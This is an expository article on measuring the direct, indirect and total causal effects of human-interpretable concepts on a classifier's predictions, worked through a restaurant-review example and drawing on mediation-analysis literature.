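# Direct, Indirect and Total Effects of a Concept on a Classifier When Concepts Cause One Another

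## Concepts that cause other concepts, and the classifier that reads the result

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms of properties that people have words for, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review or the age of a person in a photograph. The model is usually a classifier, a trained program that takes a text or an image and returns a class or a score. Many explanation methods give a weight to each word or pixel, because those are the classifier's inputs. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that these weights are often not at the level at which people reason. They describe an experiment with captioned photographs, such as a taxi with the word "cab" printed below it. One classifier relied on the picture and another on the caption, and 50 people had to work out which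 was which. With maps of the important pixels, 52% answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, while almost everyone answered correctly with importance scores for the two concepts.

A concept here is a variable that can take different values (good or poor service, young or old), and the explanation measures how much the prediction changes when the concept changes. But concepts also change one another. A rude waiter can make the same dish seem worse, so poor service can affect the prediction both through the diner's complaints about the waiter and through less warm comments about the food. Anyone who reports a single number for "service" has to decide whether to include its effect through the comments about food. Causal statistics provides the tools for stating that choice exactly, in particular mediation analysis, which studies effects that pass through intermediate variables.

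### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces the approach to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s wrote a symptom as a multiple of a disease plus a remainder. Algebra alone could not carry Wright's meaning, since anyone can rearrange such an equation until the symptom seems to produce the disease. Wright therefore drew arrows beside the equations to fix their direction. For a restaurant review the equations might be:

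- S = f_S(U_S), the quality of the service
- F = f_F(S, U_F), the quality of the food as the diner perceives it
- X = f_X(S, F, U_X), the text of the review
- predicted rating = f(X)

The U's are background terms that stand for everything the modeller leaves unexplained, such as which waiter was on shift, how fussy the diner is and how the diner writes. The arrow from service to food means that S appears in the second equation. Leaving F out of the first equation assumes that the food has no influence on the service. Pearl stresses that a model's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, since an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown size. The last equation contains neither S nor F because the classifier's only input is the text. It is also the only equation that a researcher knows exactly, since the others are guesses about how diners and restaurants behave.

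The intervention do(S = 1) sets service to "good" by replacing the equation for S with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. F is then computed from the new value of S, and X from the new values of both S and F. This differs from selecting existing reviews in which the service was good, because the restaurants in those reviews also have whatever made their service good.

Counterfactuals go further than interventions because they concern a particular case whose outcome has already occurred. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. A player who will win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly calls heads and loses. Intervening on the call has no effect, since heads and tails each win half the time. But the counterfactual keeps the coin's actual landing fixed, so calling tails on this flip would have won the player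 $10,000.

Calculating a counterfactual in a structural causal model takes three steps. Abduction finds the background terms that fit the case, action replaces the equation for the concept under study, and prediction runs the remaining equations again with the same background terms. For a review of a dinner with good service, this produces a counterfactual input, the review that the same diner would have written about the same evening had the service been poor. Nobody observes both reviews, and Wang and colleagues point out that counterfactual quantities therefore usually rest on stronger assumptions than interventional ones, and often on untestable ones.

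### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, brought this machinery to concept explanations. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), an input X and a classifier f, they defined the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)],

where E denotes an average over the inputs that the intervened model generates. Statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect, with the concept in the role of the treatment.

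Goyal and colleagues were concerned that correlations between concepts can mislead explanation methods. If most street photographs with bicycles also contain cars, a method may name "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle" even when the classifier doesn't use cars. They showed this error on an artificial dataset of horizontal and vertical bars, in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network they trained to tell the orientations apart learned not to use colour. Recolouring a bar left the prediction unchanged, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, a widely used method, finds a concept's direction in a network's internal activations and counts how often a small step in that direction raises the class score. It gave colour 1.0, the highest score possible. With a split of 99% to 1%, the network did use colour, and the CaCE rose to 0.58. The plain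 difference in average prediction between images of the two colours, which is the CaCE formula without the do-operators, was 1.00.

An average over all inputs cannot explain one prediction. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark built on restaurant reviews, accordingly defined an individual version. For an input x that arose from background conditions u, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of changing C to c′ is

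ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x).

The first term is the classifier's prediction on the counterfactual input, averaged over any randomness that u does not determine. The second is the prediction the classifier actually made.

Neither formula includes the other concepts, and what happens to them depends on the causal model behind the do-operator. Goyal and colleagues drew a dashed line between concepts in their graph to mark possible confounding, meaning that another concept, not shown, may influence both. In their equations, which match the graph, one function produces all the concepts together from a shared background term, the intervention then overwrites a single concept, and the image is generated from the result. They explicitly assume that one concept can be set while all the others stay the same, but add that this may fail when concepts exclude one another.

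Besides mutual exclusion, another awkward case arises when the overwritten concept causes one of the others. In the equations of Goyal and colleagues, the second concept keeps its original value. In a model with a separate equation for the second concept, the same do-expression would make it respond to the change. Their example of a "doctor" classifier shows that they meant the second concept to stay fixed, since the ideal intervention on gender replaces each man in the picture with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way. The comparison therefore excludes any influence of gender on how doctors dress. The bars experiment cannot settle which reading is preferable, because a bar's colour does not affect its orientation.

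Later work has often taken the other reading. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) keep both formulas but write a full structural causal model of the concepts, so that a change in one concept passes through the equations of all those downstream before a language model composes the text. In their model of job applications, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience, so an intervention on gender can change these too. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether language models explain their own answers faithfully, notes that "causal effect" usually means the total effect in the causality literature. It defines the individual effect of a concept as a total effect, rather than a direct effect, which holds the other concepts fixed. The same name is therefore used for two different estimands, the exact quantities that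 methods aim to estimate.

### The review example and its total effect

A small example makes the difference visible. Service S is good (1) or poor (0), and so is perceived food quality F. Service influences food: when a restaurant provides good service, 80% of diners find the food good, and when it provides poor service, 50% do. In symbols, P(F = 1) is 0.8 under do(S = 1) and 0.5 under do(S = 0). There is no confounding, so no outside factor moves any two of service, food and the wording of the review together. The classifier predicts a star rating from the text. Averaged over all the reviews that diners with a given experience would write, its prediction g(S, F) is:

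| | Food poor (F = 0) | Food good (F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Service poor (S = 0) | 1.5 stars | 3.0 stars |
| Service good (S = 1) | 2.0 stars | 4.5 stars |

The total effect of service is the change in the average prediction when service changes and the concepts it influences are allowed to change in response. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) calls the total effect the easiest causal relationship to interpret, define and estimate, since it is what a randomised experiment measures. Restaurants could measure it without asking diners about the food, by tossing a coin to decide whether each table gets good or bad service and passing the resulting reviews to the classifier.

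Under good service, 80% of the reviews come from the cell with 4.5 stars and 20% from the cell with 2.0:

0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0 stars.

Under poor service the shares are equal:

0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 stars.

The total effect is 4.0 − 2.25 = 1.75 stars.

The assumption of Goyal and colleagues gives a different figure, which also depends on how many diners ordinarily receive good service. If half do, then 65% of all diners find the food good (the average of 80% and 50%), and setting the service by force leaves that share unchanged. The average prediction is 0.65 × 4.5 + 0.35 × 2.0 = 3.625 stars with good service and 0.65 × 3.0 + 0.35 × 1.5 = 2.475 with poor, a difference of 1.15 stars. The classifier and the formula are the same as before, so the figure differs only because the food no longer changes with the service.

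Gaps of this kind occur with real classifiers, though their size varies widely. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explained a network that classifies photographs of celebrities as attractive or not attractive. They took young women without makeup whom the network had classed as not attractive, and computed the probability that adding makeup would change the classification. The probability was 0.410 when makeup could alter other concepts in their causal model, such as how pointed the nose looks, and 0.353 when they treated all concepts as independent. For one photograph given to a second network, which classified age, making the woman old changed the classification with probability 0.121 if grey hair and glasses could follow from age, and with probability zero if they could not. Across all the people whom that network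 had correctly classed as young, however, the two figures were 0.972 and 0.966. All of these numbers depend on a causal graph that the researchers derived partly from correlations, using a language model to choose the direction of the arrows.

The 1.75 stars are an average, and two probabilities for F were enough to compute it. Computing an individual effect takes more information. For example, diners who had good service and liked the food write reviews that receive 4.5 stars on average. Given the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5% of these diners could still have liked the food had the service been poor, depending on how much the people who would like it under poor service overlap with those who would like it under good service. The average fall in the predicted rating for this group could therefore be anything from 2.06 to 2.44 stars. Bjøru and colleagues report a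 range of the same kind for the makeup question, from 0.401 to 0.442, which covers every set of equations compatible with their graph and data. The figure for independent concepts is below this range.

### Mediators, confounders and common effects

Food quality in the review example is a mediator because service changes it and it changes the text that the classifier reads. A confounder is a common cause of the concept under study and the outcome. Mediators and confounders require opposite treatment, yet they can look the same in data. Pearl notes in his overview that any intermediate variable on a causal path meets the old statistical definition of a confounder, because it is associated with both the cause and the outcome.

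The review example shows this if we keep its numbers but change what causes what. Suppose service has no influence on food, but attentive owners hire both good waiters and good cooks. Half of the diners are served well, and 80% of these like the food, compared with 50% of the others. The gap between well-served and badly served diners is still 1.75 stars. But forcing a waiter to be polite no longer improves anyone's opinion of the cooking, so the total effect of service is 1.15 stars. The other 0.60 comes from the owners' hiring.

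The standard remedy is adjustment, which here means comparing diners who have the same opinion of the food and then averaging the results. Good service adds 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 stars among diners who liked the food and 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 among those who did not. Weighted by 65% and 35%, the average is 1.15 stars, which is correct for the story about owners. The same calculation also gives 1.15 in the original example, but the total effect there is 1.75. The adjusted figure is too low because comparing only diners with the same opinion of the food leaves out the effect that good service has by changing that opinion. A different split between good and poor service would not correct the error, since no weighted average of 1.5 and 0.5 can reach 1.75.

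Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) explain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that an analyst who wants the total effect should adjust for common causes and leave open every path through which the effect flows. They also warn against adjusting for consequences of the mediator, because this is equivalent to partly adjusting for the mediator itself. The warning matters for classifiers because their inputs contain many such consequences. For example, the word "delicious" in a review is a consequence of perceived food quality, so holding it constant blocks some of the effect that service has through perceived food quality. Goyal and colleagues similarly point out that the pixels of an image are caused by the concepts, so a researcher cannot simply adjust for them.

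A common effect, which is a variable that two others both influence, causes a different problem. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently. Once a witness reports that at least one came up tails, learning that the first is heads tells us that the second is tails. Suppose a website publishes only reviews from diners who complain about the service or the food. Every published review with good service then describes poor food, and these reviews average 2.0 stars. The reviews with poor service all appear, and they average 2.25 stars. Among published reviews, good service therefore seems to lower a restaurant's rating by a quarter of a star, although its total effect is to raise the rating by 1.75 stars.

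These rules still allow an analyst to hold a mediator fixed on purpose. Pearl describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself act on the disease or change how the drug works. The total effect measures how much the drug helps a population that keeps taking aspirin as it does now. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment needs the drug's direct effect, with aspirin and without it. Holding food quality fixed also answers a real question about the classifier, but there are several ways to do it, and they give different numbers whenever the effect of service depends on the food. In the review example, the effect of service is 1.5 stars when the food is good and 0.5 when it is poor. How much of the 1.75 stars is due to the service itself, and how much to the food that seemed better because of it, therefore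 depends on how food quality is held fixed.

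## The controlled direct effect: changing one concept while another is held fixed

The simplest way to hold food quality fixed is to choose a value for it and force that value on every case. With C for the concept under study, M for the mediator and m for the chosen value, the controlled direct effect of changing C from c to c′ is

CDE(m) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, M = m)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c, M = m)].

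In each term, we intervene on both C and M. C can then no longer change M, so any difference between the two terms must come from C affecting the input by a route other than M. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces such comparisons to work that Robins, a biostatistician, published in 1986 on treatments given in sequence. Robins wanted to know whether the first treatment would still affect the outcome if every patient then received the second.

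*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the definition to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, yet within departments women did about as well as men. Women had applied more often to the departments with the most applicants per place, so choice of department is a mediator between sex and admission. The controlled direct effect for mathematics is the difference in admissions between two hypothetical cases in which everyone has to apply to the mathematics department: one where every form states "male" and one where every form states "female". The controlled direct effect for history may be different.

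In the review example, the two differences used to calculate the adjusted figure of 1.15 stars are controlled direct effects. CDE(food poor) is 0.5 stars and CDE(food good) is 1.5 stars.

The gap of one star between these results is an interaction. Good service alone adds 0.5 stars and good food alone adds 1.5, for a sum of 2.0, but together they add 3.0. The double intervention removes the influence of service on food, so the extra star must come from how diners write or from how the classifier scores what they write. If each diner describes the waiter in one passage and the food in another, and the wording of each passage doesn't depend on the other experience, then the interaction is inside the classifier, which adds more for praise of the waiter when the review also praises the food.

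### One effect for each level

The statement "the direct effect of service is 0.5 stars" is incomplete without a condition such as "when the food is poor". The number of controlled direct effects grows quickly with the number of mediators. Ten yes-or-no mediators have 1,024 combinations of values, each with its own effect.

A controlled direct effect of zero at one level of the fixed concept also doesn't show that the classifier ignores the other concept. Pearl counts a variable as having a controlled direct effect if changing it alters the outcome for at least one setting of the other variables. A classifier might give 1.5 stars to every review with poor food, however good the service, and otherwise match the one in the example. Someone who tested it only on reviews with poor food would conclude that it ignores service, although good service adds 1.5 stars to its rating whenever the food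 is good.

Researchers who want a single number can average over levels, but they then have to state the weights. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, call the result a standardized direct effect. The mediator is drawn at random from a stated distribution, the same one for both values of the concept. They compare this with the way statisticians compare death rates in two places, by applying the same mix of ages to both. The 1.15 stars that follow from the assumption of Goyal and colleagues are an average of this kind, with weights of 65% for good food and 35% for poor. On a website where 90% of diners like the food, the same classifier would have a standardized direct effect of 1.4 stars, and on one where 20% do, 0.7. (Natural direct effects take the weights from the values that the mediator would have had without the change.)

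### Why subtraction does not give the indirect effect

The total effect of service is 1.75 stars. Subtracting the controlled direct effect leaves 1.25 stars if food is held at poor and 0.25 if it is held at good, and nothing in the definition favours either remainder as the indirect effect.

Didelez and colleagues give a more basic reason to avoid the subtraction. A controlled direct effect can vary with the fixed variable even when that variable is not a mediator. In the story about attentive owners, service does not influence food and has a total effect of 1.15 stars. The two controlled direct effects are still 0.5 and 1.5 stars, so subtraction gives an "indirect effect" of 0.65 or −0.35 stars even though no indirect path exists. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* also warns that the difference has no meaningful causal interpretation when the two causes interact.

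When service and food do not interact, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect. If reviews with good service and good food received 3.5 stars instead of 4.5, good service would add 0.5 stars whether the food was good or bad, and its total effect would be 0.95 stars. The difference of 0.45 stars equals the indirect effect, since good service raises the share of diners who like the food by 30 percentage points and liking the food adds 1.5 stars.

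Unlike the direct effect, the indirect effect cannot be measured by holding a variable fixed, as Pearl explains. Fixing a variable blocks only the paths that run through it, and the direct path from service to the review has no variable in the middle to fix.

### What the measurement requires

The calculation of the controlled direct effects did not use the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, which describe how service influences food. A researcher could be badly wrong about that influence and still get both effects right, given reviews with all four combinations of service and food. This is one of the main arguments for reporting direct effects. The total effect requires far more knowledge, especially for a single image. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels almost never determine what an image would have looked like had a concept been different,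 and that adding the correct causal graph is still not enough.

In medicine, fixing a mediator for everyone can seem artificial. *Cross-direct effects in settings with two mediators* considers the effect of smoking on lung cancer and calls setting everybody's other illnesses to the same levels "a clearly unrealistic intervention". This objection is weaker for a classifier, because a researcher needs only a text or an image with the required properties.

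Selecting such inputs from existing reviews can bias the estimate, however. The review example assumes there is no confounding, but in practice easy-going diners may both forgive a mediocre dish and write more warmly. They would then be overrepresented among badly served people who liked the food. Their warm prose would raise the predicted rating for poor service, making the effect of service look too small. Rewriting only the passage about the waiter avoids this problem, provided that the new wording changes nothing except the service described.

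### Rare and impossible combinations

Both terms of the definition need inputs in which the mediator has the chosen value, but some combinations of concept and mediator values rarely occur. Pan and Bareinboim use the example of editing a photograph of a woman to show her older, where age influences hair colour. They describe two faults in editing methods that ignore causal links. The edit may turn her into a man if the older people in the training photographs are mostly men, and it may also fail to give her grey hair. The change of sex would spoil any estimate of the effect of age, but the missing grey hair is a fault only if we want the total effect. The controlled direct effect of age at "no grey hair" requires an older woman without grey hair. The effect at "grey hair" requires young faces with grey hair, which exist but are rare.

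Other combinations cannot occur. If "taken by day" and "taken at night" are separate yes-or-no concepts, no photograph can have both set to yes, so the controlled direct effect of one with the other held at yes is undefined. The solution is to treat them as two values of a single concept, the time of day. Goyal and colleagues provide a version of their measure that compares one value with another for concepts with several values.

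Merging does not suit concepts that are distinct but incompatible at certain values. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention children who are retired and people who finished school before they were born. Such records arise when a method shuffles one column of a dataset and leaves the others in place. Age and employment are separate concepts, and the effect of being a child rather than an adult can still be measured among students, who may be either, but not among retired people, none of whom are children. A program that takes a table as input will still return a score for a retired seven-year-old, so the mistake can easily go unnoticed.

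### When the mediator is part of the concept

Suppose an analyst treats every visible sign of age (wrinkles, hair, skin and posture) as a mediator and holds them all fixed. If "age" means years since birth, the intervention makes sense but doesn't change the photograph. The classifier sees only the photograph, so the controlled direct effect is zero for every possible classifier, including one trained to estimate age. If "age" means looking old, the intervention is contradictory, because it would have to make a person look old without changing any visible sign of age.

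Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories often have this problem. For example, an analyst might draw a causal arrow from being Catholic to believing that the pope is infallible, then hold the belief fixed. But if the pope's role is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, the belief is not a separate effect of being Catholic. They compare this with trying to study water without one of its hydrogen atoms, when removing the atom leaves a hydroxide ion. They make the same argument about sex and choice of department, because the subjects people regard as suitable for men or women are part of what it means to be male or female in our society.

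They concede that one can easily tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the decision. One can do the same with a classifier, and the resulting number is a valid measure of its response to a description of an unusual Catholic. They object to calling that number "the effect of being Catholic, with belief removed" because the name assumes that being Catholic can be separated from holding the belief.

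Philosophers of causation disagree about what to do in such cases. James Woodward's influential definition of a direct cause requires an intervention that changes the outcome while all other variables stay fixed. In *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, Baetu reports that Woodward later replied to critics that one should not control for the facts that make up a property when testing that property. On this view, an analyst who makes a face look older should let the wrinkles and grey hair change too. Baetu objects that an experiment which changes several things at once cannot show which of them caused the outcome.

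The two positions are easier to reconcile in explaining a classifier than in metaphysics. Changing all the signs of age together shows how much looking old matters to the classifier. To find out which signs it uses, the analyst can treat wrinkles as the concept and hold hair colour fixed, since neither is part of the other. Concepts in reviews are harder to separate. Soup that arrives cold is both a failure of service and a worse soup, so holding the food at "good" excludes one way service can be poor.

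### Do unusual inputs reveal normal behaviour?

Suppose that every old person in a set of photographs has grey hair and lined skin, and that no young person has either. One classifier detects old people by their skin and another by their hair, so they agree on every photograph. But if we change age while holding hair colour fixed, only the first classifier's prediction changes. We can distinguish the two only by testing faces that never occur in the data, which is the best reason for testing such faces. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends tests on impossible inputs when an explanation should reflect the behaviour of a particular model rather than the correlations in the data.

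Borgonovo and colleagues object that a model has to extrapolate on such inputs, which makes the explanation unreliable. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states that a model that predicts well on real data does not necessarily predict well on inputs that could never occur in real data. The disagreement is partly about aims. Borgonovo and colleagues judge a method by whether it finds the variables that matter in the process that produced the data, and for that purpose a wrong prediction about a retired child is an error. It is not an error for someone who wants to know what the classifier does with the record, because the score is the classifier's actual output.

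But the objection also affects people who care only about the model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier experiments with models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, for realistic inputs. The experimenters changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. Explanations that drew on those inputs then gave the attribute no importance, although the models still used it for every real person. A model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on realistic ones, even when it is measured perfectly.

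Using only realistic inputs also has a drawback. Taufiq and colleagues show that methods that rely on observed correlations can give two correlated features similar importance when the model uses only one. In the photograph example, comparing real old people with real young ones would produce the same result for the skin classifier and the hair classifier.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the intervention but averages only over inputs inside a realistic region. This protects against the manipulation, but the mediator no longer has the same distribution on both sides of the comparison. If the region excludes young people with grey hair, the average for the young covers only other hair colours, while the average for the old includes grey. Some of the effect of grey hair then counts as an effect of age. One of the remedies Borgonovo and colleagues propose is to change a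 feature only by small steps around real cases, for example by making a 45-year-old two years older with the same hair. This suits age in years but not a yes-or-no concept, which can't be changed in small steps.

With the controlled direct effect, the analyst can choose to hold the other concept fixed at a level where there is enough data. In the review example, if half the diners receive good service, even the rarest combination, good service with poor food, makes up 10% of all reviews, so ordinary reviews are enough to estimate the effect at both levels. Real photographs include both old and young people without grey hair, so the analyst can estimate the effect of age among them. But few young people have grey hair, so an estimate of the effect of age among grey-haired people will mostly reflect how the classifier responds to faces it has seldom seen.

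## Natural direct and indirect effects

A controlled direct effect gives every diner the same opinion of the food. In the review example, only half of the diners would like the food after poor service if their opinions were not fixed this way. The natural direct effect keeps this variation. It is the change in the prediction when the service changes but each diner's opinion of the food stays as it would have been without the change. The natural indirect effect is the change in the prediction when the service stays the same but each diner's opinion becomes what it would have been if the service had changed.

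Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland introduced these effects in a 1992 paper. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* compares the paper's importance for mediation analysis to that of *On the Origin of Species* for biology. Robins and Greenland also pointed out that measuring the effects would require testing the same people both with and without the treatment, and that no experiment on two separate groups can replace this. Pearl recalls in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) that researchers then neglected the effects for nine years because they seemed to have no empirical content. Interest revived when he showed in 2001 which assumptions would let researchers determine the effects from ordinary data.

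Pearl's 2001 paper distinguishes the natural direct effect from the controlled direct effect with a special case of the aspirin example. A patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and the drug helps her only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on her, because without it she would take no aspirin, and the drug alone does nothing. If a doctor gives her aspirin whether or not she takes the drug, the drug's controlled direct effect is not zero.

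### A counterfactual inside a counterfactual

Let Y be the classifier's prediction for a case, and let Y(c, m) be the prediction it would make if an intervention set the concept C to c and the mediator M to m. Let M(c\*) be the value that the mediator would take in the same case if C were c\*. Inserting one into the other gives the nested counterfactual

Y(c, M(c\*)),

the prediction when the concept is c but the mediator has the value that it would have had under c\*. In the review example, Y(good, F(poor)) is the rating of the review that a diner would write after good service if she still had the opinion of the food that she would have formed after poor service. When c and c\* are the same, the expression reduces to the ordinary counterfactual Y(c).

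For a change from c to c′, the natural effects are

NDE = E[Y(c′, M(c))] − E[Y(c, M(c))]

NIE = E[Y(c′, M(c′))] − E[Y(c′, M(c))].

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the term E[Y(c′, M(c))] appears with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other. Controlled effects do not have this property.

The review example has four averages of this kind:

| | Food as after poor service (50% like it) | Food as after good service (80% like it) |
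|---|---|---|
| Service poor | 2.25 stars | 2.70 stars |
| Service good | 3.25 stars | 4.00 stars |

The 2.25 and 4.00 stars are the averages whose difference is the total effect of 1.75 stars. The 3.25 stars come from 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 2.0, combining the ratings for good service with the opinions of food that follow poor service. The 2.70 stars come from 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1.5. The natural direct effect is therefore 3.25 − 2.25 = 1.0 star, and the natural indirect effect is 4.00 − 3.25 = 0.75 stars.

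### Two orders, two answers

This calculation goes down the left column of the table and then across the bottom row, changing the service first and the food second. It could also go across the top row and then down the right column. The indirect effect is then 2.70 − 2.25 = 0.45 stars and the direct effect is 4.00 − 2.70 = 1.30 stars. These also add up to 1.75.

Both direct effects are averages of the same two controlled direct effects, 0.5 stars when the food is poor and 1.5 stars when it is good. Equal weights give 1.0, and weights of 20% and 80% give 1.3. Both indirect effects come from the same increase of 30 percentage points in the share of diners who like the food. Liking the food adds 1.5 stars to the rating after poor service and 2.5 stars after good service, so the indirect effects are 30% of these amounts, or 0.45 and 0.75 stars.

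*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls an effect "pure" when whatever stays fixed has its value from before the change, and "total" when it has its value from after the change. A pure direct effect (1.0) thus goes with a total indirect effect (0.75), and a total direct effect (1.3) with a pure indirect effect (0.45). Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, write all four averages as a single equation. For the review example, with s and s\* equal to 0 for poor service and 1 for good, it is

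E[Y(s, F(s\*))] = 2.25 + 1.0 s + 0.45 s\* + 0.3 s s\*.

The last coefficient, which statisticians call the mediated interaction, is the entire difference between the two orders. A good opinion of the food adds one more star after good service than after poor service, and good service raises the share of diners with that opinion by 30 percentage points. The resulting 0.3 stars require both good service and the better opinion of the food, so whether they count as direct or indirect is a matter of convention.

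In Pearl's aspirin case, the mediated interaction can be the whole effect. If neither the drug alone nor aspirin alone helps the patient, her pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, yet she recovers when she gets the drug and takes aspirin as a result.

Definitions of the indirect effect differ. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it with the cause at its new value, so that it and the pure direct effect add up to the total. Pearl defines it with the cause at its old value, so his direct and indirect effects of service, 1.0 and 0.45 stars, add up to 0.3 stars less than the total. In the 2014 article, Pearl interprets the 0.75 stars given by the first definition as the part of the effect owed to mediation, because they would disappear if opinions of the food could not respond to the service. He treats the 0.45 stars as the part explained by mediation, because they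 would remain if service could affect the review only by changing those opinions. Pearl objects to calling the 0.75 an indirect effect of better service because it describes the opposite change, the drop in the rating of well-served diners if they had the opinions of food that follow poor service.

### The four-way decomposition

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a finer division that avoids the choice. As *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets it out, the analyst picks a reference level for the mediator and divides the total effect into four parts. With poor food as the reference level, the parts in the review example are:

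| Component | Calculation | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect when the food is poor | 2.0 − 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Reference interaction | 1.0 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Mediated interaction | 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.5) | 0.30 |
| Pure indirect effect | (3.0 − 1.5) × (0.8 − 0.5) | 0.45 |
| Total effect | | 1.75 |

The 1.0 in the two interaction rows is the one-star interaction between service and food. The reference interaction comes from the half of diners who would have liked the food even after poor service. For them, good service adds 1.5 stars instead of 0.5, even if their opinion of the food doesn't change.

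These parts combine to give the earlier effects. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction add up to the pure direct effect of 1.0. The mediated interaction can be counted as direct, which raises the direct effect to 1.3, or as indirect, which raises the indirect effect from 0.45 to 0.75.

The reference level affects only how the pure direct effect is divided. With good food as the reference, the controlled direct effect is 1.5 stars and the reference interaction is −0.5, while the other two parts stay the same. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* also describes an overall percentage due to interaction, which is the sum of the two interaction terms divided by the total effect. This percentage would be 46% with poor food as the reference and −11% with good food, so it is meaningful only if the analyst states the reference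 level.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the mediated interaction, which researchers often regard as a nuisance, can be informative in its own right. It is often informative for a classifier. If it is large, someone who tests two concepts separately, starting from reviews in which everything went badly, will underestimate their combined effect.

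### What "43% through food" has to specify

The total indirect effect is 43% of the total effect of service, and the pure indirect effect is 26%. Anyone who attributes a percentage to food must therefore at least state whether they hold service at good or at poor while the opinion of the food changes. This choice can even reverse the sign of the indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives an example in which a treatment raises the mediator by one unit, and the mediator raises the outcome by 1 without the treatment but lowers it by 0.5 with it. The indirect effect is +1 if the treatment is held absent and −0.5 if it is held present.

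The share of an effect that is indirect also depends on the scale. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) also defines natural effects as ratios, which multiply to the total instead of adding up to it. Good service multiplies the average predicted rating by 1.78, with a factor of 1.44 from the direct effect and 1.23 from the indirect effect. The share through food is 36% when measured in logarithms, compared with 43% when measured in differences. Classifiers often produce both a probability and an unscaled score, so the share can depend on which one is used.

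Percentages of the total effect are misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl's 2001 paper mentions a contraceptive pill that was suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also lowers the risk of thrombosis indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which raise it. The two effects could nearly cancel, and each would then be many times as large as the total. It is better to report such effects in their original units.

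*A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns that an indirect effect of 50% does not mean that blocking the mediator would prevent half of the outcomes due to the cause. In the review example, the share of the effect of service that goes through food is 43% or 26%, but giving every diner poor food would remove 71% of the effect, and giving every diner good food would remove 14%.

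### The mediation formula

Nobody observes Y(good, F(poor)), so the 3.25 stars in the table came from a formula that replaces it with observable quantities. Let W stand for measured background characteristics that the concept does not influence, such as the type of restaurant. The mediation formula is

E[Y(c, M(c\*)) | W] = Σ_m E[Y | C = c, M = m, W] × P(M = m | C = c\*, W),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the mediator. An average over W then gives the figure for all cases. The standard justification makes four assumptions, each of which has to hold among cases with the same W:

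1. The concept and the prediction have no other common causes: Y(c, m) is independent of C.
2. The mediator and the prediction have no other common causes: Y(c, m) is independent of M among cases with the same C.
3. The concept and the mediator have no other common causes: M(c) is independent of C.
4. Cross-world independence: Y(c, m) is independent of M(c\*), even when c and c\* differ.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* derives the formula in a few lines, which show where each assumption enters. Leaving out W for brevity, the derivation starts by sorting the cases according to the value of M(c\*):

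E[Y(c, M(c\*))] = Σ_m E[Y(c, m) | M(c\*) = m] × P(M(c\*) = m).

This step is only arithmetic. Cross-world independence then lets us drop the condition M(c\*) = m, which leaves E[Y(c, m)]. Because the concept and mediator are unconfounded, we can replace P(M(c\*) = m) with P(M = m | C = c\*), the share of observed cases with C = c\* that have mediator value m. The two assumptions about common causes of the prediction let us replace E[Y(c, m)] with E[Y | C = c, M = m], an average over observed cases.

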